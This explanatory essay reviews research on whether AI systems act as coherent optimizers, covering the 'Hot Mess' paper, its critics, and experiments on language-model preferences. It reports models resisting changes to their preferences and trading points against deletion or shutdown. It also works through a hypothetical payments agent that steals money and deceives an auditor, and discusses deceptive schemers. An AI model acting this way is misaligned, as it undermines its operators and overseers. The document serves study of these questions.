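According to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, Branwen's comment is enough to refute Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 post. Branwen's version of the argument is cruder than the original, since Sohl-Dickstein did expect incoherent AI to cause harm through accidents. But to conclude that incoherence makes a catastrophe less likely, Sohl-Dickstein needs to show that it reduces the danger by more than AI's growing power increases it.

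He had anticipated this problem. An entity's effective capability, he wrote, is roughly a product:

effective capability = total capability × fraction applied coherently

If an AI has a total capability of 10 and applies 80% of it coherently, its effective capability is 8. A successor with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% of it coherently is much messier, but its effective capability is 30, nearly four times as high. After a tenfold rise in capability, a system becomes less effective only if the coherent fraction falls below a tenth of its earlier value.

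The survey cannot show how fast that fraction falls, because respondents only ranked the entities. A crow ranked five places above an ant could be twice as intelligent or a thousand times as intelligent. Sohl-Dickstein had also told the first group to ignore how effectively each entity used its intelligence, although that would matter most to a weaker neighbor. He recommended measuring effective capability in experiments. Branwen doubted that anyone could separate intelligence from how effectively it is used, because any realistic estimate of an agent's power already includes how hard it is for the agent to stay coherent.

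The amoeba comparison has limits too. Humans kill huge numbers of amoebas without endangering them as a group, because amoebas are everywhere and breed quickly. Gorillas are a more worrying comparison. They are few and breed slowly, and people with many unrelated aims have cleared the forests they live in without any single plan against them. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that humans often sabotage themselves and still control the fate of gorillas, and concluded that an incoherent superintelligence would be harder to align and more worrying.

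Unlike gorillas, however, people could organize a defense, and an AI would probably have to keep working against them for some time to defeat them. A commenter on the 2023 post thought human levels of coherence would be enough for that. Another thought a messy superintelligence would endanger humanity mainly if humans were a real threat to it, just as people don't spend their energy hunting down every ant.

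In a 2026 reply to critics, Sohl-Dickstein said that a model whose failures vary a great deal still seemed much better than one whose failures are consistent, because its bad behavior would be less likely to be coordinated across copies and over time. In a conflict, a thousand copies with a thousand passing aims would have trouble cooperating. But he has also said it is worryingly plausible that humans will lose control of many hot messes, which is close to what happened to gorillas when humans came to dominate them.

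### Replacing impressions with measurements

The survey shows that a small group of informed people tended to see more intelligent entities as less coherent. Anyone who thinks smarter systems are obviously more coherent should explain why these people had the opposite impression. But the survey is weak evidence about any actual trend, and weaker still about AI systems far more capable than those of 2023.

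Sohl-Dickstein proposed asking more people simpler questions, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter, and calculating ratings from the answers the way chess ratings are calculated from games. He also wanted to vary the definition of coherence to see whether the result depended on it. Ideally, researchers would replace people's impressions with measurements. They could use the computing power spent on training a model as a rough measure of its intelligence. To measure coherence, they could estimate how much of an animal's food or time goes to activities unrelated to survival and reproduction, or how much of an organization's money goes to things unrelated to its mission. These estimates would require awkward decisions, such as whether a young animal's play counts as waste.

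For AI models, he suggested testing how much performance changes when researchers slightly alter the task or the random seed, the number that sets the randomness in a run. This is much easier to measure than an ant's priorities, and it doesn't require guessing the model's goal. But a model that pursued the wrong goal in every run would pass the test, so researchers also need to find out what its choices have in common.

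## Experiments on whether language models have consistent preferences

Since 2025, several teams have had large language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for one ranking that explains each model's choices. Some concluded that the models have coherent values, and others that they don't. The teams were mostly testing different things, only some of which matter to whether advanced AI will be a coherent optimizer.

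### From forced choices to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a kayak or a horse, the model becoming a senior executive at Google, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers showed a model two descriptions at a time, labeled A and B, and told it to answer with the letter of the one it would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times and showed each pair in both orders.

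The result for each pair is a percentage. To turn the percentages into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the value of an outcome o varies a little each time the question comes up, following a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

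where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 0, the horse 1 and a furnished apartment 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the horse over the kayak 84% of the time, and the apartment over the horse equally often. It should choose the apartment over the kayak 98% of the time, and researchers can predict this without asking about that pair.

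The researchers use a computer to find the means and variances that best reproduce the model's answers, then check how often the fitted utilities predict its usual choice on pairs left out of the fit. Chance accuracy is about 50%. Circular preferences would also lower accuracy, since no set of means can reproduce them.

The method can't detect every kind of inconsistency, because a model that must answer A or B can't say "neither". Thornley's collector, who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album, would have to pick one, and her answers might look like indifference. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that a model's preferences are becoming complete, but a model could answer a forced question decisively and still have a preferential gap.

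Some models also give the same letter when the order of the options is swapped. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues think models express indifference this way, because the utilities predicted choices much better once the researchers averaged over both orders, which counts such pairs as 50–50. But a bias toward one letter, just strong enough to decide close cases, would produce the same improvement.

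### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and found that preferences became more consistent as scores on a standard exam of general knowledge rose. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle was below 1%. The accuracy of the fitted utilities on held-out pairs also rose steadily with exam scores.

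Larger models also came closer to maximizing expected utility in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The utility they gave a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its prizes. This was true even when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, such as the chance of a particular party winning an election. Larger models also seemed to value some situations as means to an end. In 20 small scenarios, they valued a situation more if it was likely to lead to something good. This pattern broke down when the researchers used absurd probabilities, such as ones in which hard work made a promotion less likely.

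GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny such a preference when asked directly. Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, which resembles the instrumental goal of preserving one's goals.

However, such a ranking may not be hard to change. In the same work, researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. This doesn't show whether the larger models, which showed more opposition to being changed, would be harder to retrain.

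The rankings of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and its smaller version, changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels or placed the questions after long software logs, so they didn't depend on one particular wording. Their cause is less clear. The utilities of different companies' models became more alike as the models grew, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is responsible. If so, the models may be learning how a certain kind of person ranks things, as the persona account of Marks and colleagues would suggest. A model could then answer consistently without wanting what that person wants.

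### Ladders of better and worse options

Shah's objection to the coherence theorems was that any behavior fits some utility function. Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes is a somewhat stricter test, because the fit has to predict answers it hasn't seen, but those answers concern the same 500 outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) therefore tested whether a model's preferences extend to altered versions of the outcomes. If it prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B.

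They took statements from the list in *Utility Engineering* and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, write three worse and three better versions of each. An outcome that involves a generator, for example, might range from a poor generator to an excellent one. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They compared every step with the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, with each order used ten times. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives a curve of seven percentages. Here are two examples from the paper:

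| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Fails | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 90% |

The second curve fails because the model chose step 5 slightly less often than step 4, although step 5 is better. Each model produced 3,000 curves, and a model's strict monotonicity is the percentage of its curves that never fall.

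A fall is a real inconsistency if the model prefers the higher step to the lower one. When the models chose directly between steps of the same ladder, they picked the higher step 97% of the time on average. A model that prefers step 5 to step 4, step 4 to some other statement, and that statement to step 5 has circular preferences.

On average only 59.5% of curves passed. Reasoning, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers, helped most models that the researchers tested both ways:

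| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Larger models did not always do better. Among the three GPT-5.4 models, the middle one did best with and without reasoning, and the smallest one with reasoning beat the largest without it. Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, scored 60.0%, about the same as the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that more capable models are not automatically more coherent. They speculate that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, might make the small model more consistent than the larger one.

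A version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through pretraining had the lowest score, 10.1%. The fully trained version scored 79.5% without reasoning. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to read the pretrained model's preferences from its probabilities instead of its answers. Still, it suggests that much of the consistency comes from later training, which fits the view of Hägele and colleagues that developers have to train a language model to behave like an optimizer.

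The scores are a poor guide to which model is most coherent, because a flat curve passes. A model that always prefers a cure for a disease to any generator, good or bad, gives seven zeros. That preference is sensible, but a model that ignored the generator's quality would get the same result. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its average curves were nearly flat, and only 58% of its curves showed a statistically detectable upward trend, the lowest figure in the study. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning showed such a trend in 86% of its curves, although only a quarter of them passed.

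The test is also strict, since a single dip fails a curve. If each of the six upward steps had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only 61% of curves would pass. An average pass rate near 60% is therefore compatible with a model that moves in the right direction or stays level on more than nine in ten steps. For about 95% of ladders, the step number also helped predict choices that the researchers had left out of their analysis.

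Some dips may come from flaws in the ladders. Only 9 of the original 146 ladders fully passed the checking model's test that every step changes only the intended property. The researchers dropped 22 with strong evidence against them and kept the inconclusive ones, so at least 91 of the final 100 contain a step that may also change something else. We should also be careful with the finding that models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion, because it rests on only three ladders about personal freedom and one about religion, and these may be flawed too. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency arises because models reproduce disagreements in their training text.

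### Prices and irrelevant alternatives

The ladder results may be compatible with a cycle rate below 1%, because the two experiments compared different things. Three random outcomes from a list that includes a kayak and an asteroid strike are usually far apart in value, while neighboring steps on a ladder are so close that a small shift can reverse a choice. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that people's circular judgments are also concentrated among options they value almost equally.

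Ford and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences are consistent in amount as well as in order, which matters for shopping assistants that turn a customer's wishes into numbers. They gave six models a description of a customer's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. The models had to estimate the most the customer would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the customer indifferent between it and another.

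Suppose a model says that a customer would pay up to $200 for a hotel listed at $150, and up to $260 for one listed at $180. The customer would gain $50 from the first offer and $80 from the second, so the second hotel could raise its price by $30 before the customer became indifferent between them. If the model answers $70 when asked directly how large that increase could be, no single set of dollar values fits its answers. The researchers averaged answers over repeated calls to separate such disagreements from random variation. They found large, persistent inconsistencies, particularly between valuations of single offers and direct comparisons of two.

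These models were judging someone else's preferences, so the results are weak evidence of what the models themselves prefer. An estate agent who consistently wants commission might be just as inconsistent about what a client would pay. But the study shows that a model can rank options sensibly while giving inconsistent sizes for the preferences between them, and expected utility depends on those sizes.

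Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found something similar in choices between investments. They asked twelve models to pick a portfolio by naming a letter, given the expected return and risk of each. A language model's probabilities for the next fragment of text come from scores that the network computes:

P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

Here u_i is the score of fragment i, and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Economists use the same formula for a person whose choices depend on utility plus random noise. For any one menu, we can always treat a language model's scores as utilities. But they amount to a preference only if they stay the same when the menu changes in a way that shouldn't matter.

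The order of preference mostly stayed the same. The models almost never preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, or chose a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than another. However, the strength of their preferences changed when the researchers moved an option to another place in the list or added a third portfolio that was clearly worse. For example, if two portfolios score 2 and 1 and the temperature is 1, a model choosing between them picks the first 73% of the time. If adding the third portfolio narrows the gap from 1 to 0.2, the model still favors the first, but picks it in only 55% of the cases where it picks either of the two. A shift of the same size would reverse the preference between two portfolios that the model valued almost equally.

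All twelve models were risk-averse, to varying degrees. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a particular attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched that attitude.

### Points against deletion

The model gave up nothing in any of these choices. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) made it give something up, though only in a game. The model picked 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought an unpleasant consequence: less computing power, restrictions on its abilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In the sixth, picking 2 gave it free time. The researchers varied the intensity of each consequence from 0 to 10 and asked each question 50 times at every intensity.

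A model with preferences for gaining points and avoiding deletion should take 3 points when the threat is mild and settle for 2 when it is severe. Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models with six consequences and found meaningful coherence in only 5 of the 48 combinations. In one, choices changed smoothly with intensity, and in four they switched at a threshold. Another 17 combinations showed a weak or irregular trade-off, and 26 showed none. Newer models did not always trade off more. GPT-4o responded to all six consequences, but GPT-5 to only three.

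Three of the four thresholds involved deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 took the 3 points when there was no chance of deletion and refused them at any level above zero, but it ignored every other consequence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept taking them until the chance of deletion reached 50%. This is how an expected utility maximizer would behave if it counted deletion as a loss of some number of points. Picking 3 earns one extra point, so it is worthwhile if the chance of deletion multiplied by that loss is less than 1. Sonnet's switch between 40% and 50% implies a loss of 2 to 2.5 points, and Opus's switch between 0% and 10% implies a loss of at least 10.

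Mikaelson and colleagues treat the smooth change as the strongest evidence of coherence, though a perfect maximizer would switch sharply. A more serious problem is that they treat an absence of trade-offs as an absence of coherent preferences. The instructions set the model's goal as getting as many points as possible. A model that picked 3 every time would be following that goal perfectly, yet the researchers would classify it with a model that answered erratically. They did notice that the Claude models had a strong tendency to keep choosing the option with the most points. Few of these models traded off points against their own fate at a stable rate, but some of the others may have followed their instructions very consistently.

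The researchers also considered whether the models avoided deletion only to earn more points later. They repeated the game with a statement that this was the final round, which should have removed that motive. The responses did not fit that explanation, but the check used only ten samples at each intensity.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A person who would much rather save a thousand lives than fifty will usually work harder for the thousand. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models also work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, using outcomes that involved saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals, or adopting particular policies. The fits were very good, with held-out accuracy averaging 0.944 and the lowest of the 28 figures at 0.889.

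They then asked each model to write an essay, a summary of a grant proposal or a report on a technical failure, or to translate a text from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome the prompt had offered. This produced 8,400 comparisons.

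The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which was not distinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. A larger difference in utility between the outcomes did not raise the win rate, and the models did no better work for the prospect of saving a thousand lives than for a competition with no outcome attached. Letting the models reason first did not change the result on the essays.

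This could have happened if the models were already doing their best, or if the judges couldn't recognize better work. To check, Zhou and Ackerman asked the models plainly to try hard because the competition was important. Entries written with this appeal won 77% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Models told they were "world-class" writers or translators beat those told they were "skilled" 61% of the time. When winning would fund something harmful, entries from the models that didn't refuse won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

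The models could therefore write better when instructed to. They could also take the promised outcome into account, at least when their developers had probably trained them to avoid it. But their rankings from the forced choices didn't affect how well they wrote. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues with more mixed results, in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and what they refused to do, but had little consistent effect on how well they performed tasks.

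The models could have goals and still produce this result. They may not have believed that a sponsor existed, or they may have learned that the quality of their work shouldn't depend on who benefits. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, because of the cost.

### Which tests bear on the coherent optimizer

A utility function that fits a fixed set of choices shows that the choices follow a stable order. If the order also holds for altered options, an observer can use it to predict unseen choices. Neither result shows that the order guides anything besides the model's answers to questions of this kind. Mazeika and colleagues report that the largest models named their highest-ranked option over 60% of the time when they could answer freely, such as when asked which painting they would save from a fire. Answering freely goes somewhat beyond choosing a letter, but the model still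 only states a preference.

The coherent-optimizer model is about what a system does, so tests of action are the most relevant to it. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is evidence against the idea that current language models already pursue the rankings found by forced choice as goals. It fits the complex-system model well, because under that model a question about preferences and a request for an essay should activate different tendencies. Ajayi and colleagues' findings are less relevant, because a system could answer questions inconsistently and still pursue a goal, just as Kasparov could give inconsistent answers on other subjects and still play chess to win.

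The result doesn't rule out a consistent goal that the questions didn't test. A general goal of following instructions would explain why asking for more effort worked when promising that lives would be saved didn't, and why the Claude models kept taking the points they had been told to collect. A model with that goal could seem indifferent to almost every outcome on a list and still be quite coherent. To identify such a goal, researchers would have to let a model act long enough to encounter conflicting instructions, or obstacles that its instructions don't mention.

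## Experiments that give models the same task many times

An agent with one stable goal would usually pursue it whenever it faced the same situation. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same task many times and comparing the results. A mistake that repeats every time might come from a wrong goal, but mistakes that vary between attempts are harder to explain as the pursuit of any goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026), Hägele and colleagues made this comparison for several language models and concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail in inconsistent ways that serve no stable goal.

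### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Statisticians split the error of repeated attempts into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average attempt and the right answer, and variance measures how widely the attempts scatter around their own average. If we square the errors, the two parts add up exactly:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner should return to its dock, but stops 3 meters to the right of it on Monday and 1 meter to the left on Tuesday. The average squared error is (9 + 1)/2, or 5. The average stopping point is 1 meter to the right, so bias² is 1. Each stop was 2 meters from that average, so the variance is 4. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the total:

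error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The vacuum cleaner scores 0.8. A score of 0 means every attempt misses in the same way, and a score near 1 means the misses differ and mostly cancel out.

To apply this to a question with four options, we can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. If the correct answer is A, or (1, 0, 0, 0), and a model answers B, or (0, 1, 0, 0), the squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. Any other wrong answer also costs 2. Here are three models that answer the question many times:

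| Answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A four times in ten, and B, C and D twice each | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A nine times in ten, and B once | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The second model's bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. It is wrong six times in ten, so its total error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the remaining 0.72 is variance. The variance is also the chance that two attempts give different answers.

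The third model is the most accurate, and its attempts disagree only a quarter as often as the second model's, but it has the highest error-incoherence. If all of a model's wrong attempts at a question give the same answer, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. Hägele and colleagues intended the measure to describe what a model's failures look like, independent of how often it fails, and they point out that a model can make fewer errors than another and still have a higher score.

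The score for a set of questions is the total variance divided by the total error. Suppose one model gets each of 100 questions right nine times in ten, and gives the same wrong answer each time it misses a given question. It scores 0.9. Another model always gets the same 90 questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the other ten. It scores 0, although both models are 90% accurate.

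### Thirty attempts at each question

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, which come in several sizes. All of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave them graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. The models also had to fix problems reported in real software projects, and automated tests checked each repair (SWE-bench).

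Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. On the two knowledge tests, the researchers also placed ten different sets of example questions before the real one. They asked the Anthropic and OpenAI models for the probability that each option was correct, so that an uncertain model could divide probability among the options instead of having to pick one letter.

On SWE-bench, they scored each attempt by which tests the repaired software passed. Suppose a repair has to pass ten tests, and an agent always fails the same one. Its average squared error per test is 0.1, all of it bias. If the agent instead fails one randomly chosen test each time, it passes each test 90% of the time. The error is still 0.1, but bias² is now 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 0.9.

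For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. This penalty is infinite when a model answers with a single wrong letter, because the right answer then has a probability of zero. The researchers therefore replaced each zero with 10^−12. They also had to average the answers with a geometric mean, which exaggerates the lead of the most common answer. The second model in the table chose A only four times in ten, but its average answer by this method is about 99% A. Its bias almost vanishes, and its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.999. The researchers report similar trends with squared errors, but a score near 1 on the logarithmic scale may mean little more than that the model's most common answer was right.

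### Long reasoning and scattered errors

The researchers sorted the questions by how much reasoning a model wrote on average, divided them into equal groups and calculated the error-incoherence of each group. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in every setting. On SWE-bench, it also rose with the number of actions the agent took. Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at each reasoning length, although the larger ones got more answers right.

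When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between the two options on almost every attempt. They chose this example because it had one of the highest variances in the data, but a model with a firm preference for staying on would probably not answer this way.

Models write more when a question is difficult, so the trend might only reflect difficulty. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought the result was obvious, arguing that a harder task leads to more mistakes but gives a model no extra reason to misbehave on purpose, so mistakes must make up more of the error. This overlooks that a mistake can be consistent, as when a student picks the same tempting wrong answer to a hard exam question every time.

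To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median length and found that the longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. The same was true of SWE-bench attempts with more actions.

Another critic on LessWrong argued that this result might have nothing to do with the models. On many questions, a short argument may make only one or two wrong answers plausible, while a long argument can make several plausible. Suppose the quick attempts at a question give the right answer, A, 60% of the time and the same wrong answer, B, the other 40%. The slow attempts are equally accurate, but they go wrong in many different places, so their errors are spread evenly over B, C and D. Error-incoherence is then 0.6 for the quick attempts and 0.73 for the slow ones.

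This is a good objection to the claim that models become less steady the longer they think. It is a weaker objection to a forecast of how long tasks will fail, because it gives a reason to expect many kinds of long tasks to have many ways to go wrong. A forecaster may not care whether the variety of failures comes from the model or the task.

Another experiment in the paper is more informative about the cause. The researchers raised a setting that lets models reason for longer. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself scattered the answers, raising the setting should have scattered them more. It seems more likely that an unusually long attempt is a sign that something has gone wrong. Hägele and colleagues suspect that being able to reason for longer helps models notice and correct their errors. They tried to check this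 by counting how often the Qwen3 models wrote "Wait", which often comes before a change of mind, but the results were unclear.

### Averaging several attempts

If errors differ between attempts, combining the attempts should remove many of them. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same.

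Averaging nine attempts by the third model in the table would reduce its variance from 0.18 to 0.02 and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. The most common of its nine answers would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. The model that always answers B would gain nothing from either method. Developers can therefore correct scattered errors quite easily wherever they can repeat a task, but they need another remedy for consistent ones.

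As the researchers note, an agent usually can't repeat an action in the world, so it can't average over several attempts. But it could write nine drafts of an email to a customer before sending one, which should make many errors of judgment correctable even when the action is irreversible. This would not help if the agent misunderstood its instructions in the same way each time.

### Does size make errors more or less consistent?

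The Qwen3 models share a design and range up to 32 billion parameters, so they are useful for studying the effect of size. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easy questions, variance fell faster than bias as models grew, so the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell about as fast as on the easy ones, but variance fell much more slowly, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose. The researchers describe the rise as noisy.

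The researchers repeated the experiment with two other families of open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The pattern was similar, except that error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions did not rise with model size for Llama 3.

The paper's summary emphasizes that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, published in February 2026, a critic who posts as RobertM argued that this was technically true but selective, since the larger models were at least as coherent as the smaller ones in most experiments. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly on the fifth.

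RobertM first claimed that coherence increased with model size in almost every experiment. David Johnston, who defended part of the paper in the comments, called this false. He pointed out that Sonnet 4 was more coherent than the OpenAI models on some tasks and less coherent on others, and that the larger Claude Opus 4 was less coherent than Sonnet 4 on one task. RobertM then corrected his post.

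Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He counted three kinds of evidence about intelligence. The Qwen3 results were mixed, while his 2023 survey and an experiment on small networks that he and his colleagues had trained both linked intelligence with incoherence. But the survey recorded people's impressions of entities such as crows and governments, so it shouldn't count as much as measurements of real language models, which are mixed.

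He also argued that future models will make more scattered errors because they will attempt longer tasks, which lead to more scattered errors. This is plausible for tasks at the limit of what a model can do. But a task that is hard for one model may be easy for its successor, and errors on easy questions became more consistent as the Qwen3 models grew. A company that keeps using AI for the same work, such as processing invoices, might therefore find that errors become rarer with each new model but that a larger share of them are the same error.

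### A network trained to imitate an optimizer

The experiment on small networks tried to answer a more basic question. As a model grows, does it become good at pursuing a target before or after it learns the right target? Hägele and colleagues set up a problem with a known solution, finding the lowest point of a function

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a position given by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A determines how steeply the function rises in each direction. The experiment used an A that made the function rise 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. In two dimensions, the function would look like a long, narrow valley, where reaching the floor is easy but following it to the lowest point is slow.

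An ordinary program for this problem takes short steps of fixed length, each in the direction where the function falls fastest. The researchers recorded 20,000 runs of this program, each 4,096 steps long, and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next step from the current position. The networks wrote positions and steps as strings of digits, much as a language model writes text. The smallest network had about 47,000 parameters and the largest about 5 million.

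In the test, each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, and each predicted step determined where the next one started. The researchers had the network always write the most probable digit, so the variation came from the different starting points, not from random sampling. Bias measured how far the final positions were from the lowest point on average, and variance measured how spread out they were.

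Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point. Increasing size reduced bias much faster than variance, so most of the error remaining in the largest networks was variance. Error-incoherence rose in every network as it took more steps, but in the smaller ones it leveled off at a lower value once they lost the correct path and got stuck. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

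RobertM doubted that the experiment is evidence about dangerous AI, because the small networks ended up in the wrong place when they could not follow the path, not because they were aiming somewhere else. Johnston thought RobertM had missed the main result, how fast bias fell relative to variance, which Johnston considered some evidence that models learn the right target first. Sohl-Dickstein defended small experiments in general, noting that trends in the error of small models have often continued up to very large ones. He expects such trends to predict the errors of a superintelligence better than thought experiments do.

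He may be right about the trends, but this experiment could hardly have produced a network with a wrong goal. Every training example came from a program heading for the same lowest point, so no other target would have fit the examples equally well. By contrast, the agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests was trained in an environment that rewarded both. To find out which a model learns first, researchers would need to train small networks on paths that fit two different targets, then test them where the targets are far apart.

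### Inability, intention and rare misbehavior

RobertM's objection applies to language models too. Hägele and colleagues call failures that are mostly bias "systematic misalignment", meaning consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. But a model may always give the same wrong answer because it has learned a false fact, because the question is misleading, or because its goal is to make the reader believe that answer. Error-incoherence is 0 in all three cases. In most of the paper's tasks, such as chemistry questions, the first two causes are much more likely. So bias does not measure how often a model pursues a wrong goal, and low bias on a science test is weak evidence that the model has the right goal.

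Variance is also a poor sign that a goal is absent. Suppose the third model in the table is an agent that makes payments for a company. A now stands for paying the suppliers, and B for sending the money to an account the agent controls and altering the records to hide this. The agent does A in nine runs out of ten and B in the other. Its error-incoherence is 0.9, which would count as a hot mess in the paper's terms. But it would steal about a hundred times in a thousand runs, and each time it might carry out twenty steps in the right order, deal with unexpected obstacles and deceive an auditor.

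The measure compares outcomes between runs, so it can't detect how steadily the agent pursues a goal within a single run. In the discussion of RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors said the team had not studied some kinds of coherence, including how consistent errors are within a single attempt. Sohl-Dickstein's point that varied misbehavior is harder to coordinate seems right for a plan that needs many copies over a long time. In the payments example, the other nine hundred copies would not help the thieves and might even report them. But the lack of coordination would be little protection against harm that one agent can complete in an afternoon.

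RobertM gave the extreme example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost exactly 1, and he asked why this should reassure anyone that the model would not pursue goals contrary to his interests.

He also complained that the paper ignores deceptive schemers, AIs that behave well until they have a good opportunity to act against their developers. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, arguing that a schemer would reliably bring about an outcome people did not want, so its failures would be mostly bias. This is true if the test includes an opportunity the schemer would take. If it doesn't, the schemer will answer the science questions as well as it can, and its measured errors will be ordinary mistakes, which could be very inconsistent.

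Johnston made the best case that the results have some bearing on schemers. People who expect a coherent optimizer often argue that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good intentions will. Such an AI would still know how to get what it wanted, so it would normally have no reason to act at random, and its failures should be consistent. Mostly scattered failures would count against the theory. Johnston thought it fair to call the results extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. RobertM replied that he expects both bias and variance to fall as models improve but is not confident about which will fall faster.

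Others objected to the measure's name. One commenter compared the paper to a mistake described in a 1976 essay, "Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity", in which a researcher names a technical construct after something familiar, experiments on the construct, and announces discoveries about the familiar thing. Another noted that a perfect player would count as highly incoherent in any game that rewards varied play, such as poker, and that a model without variance would be nearly useless for creative writing.

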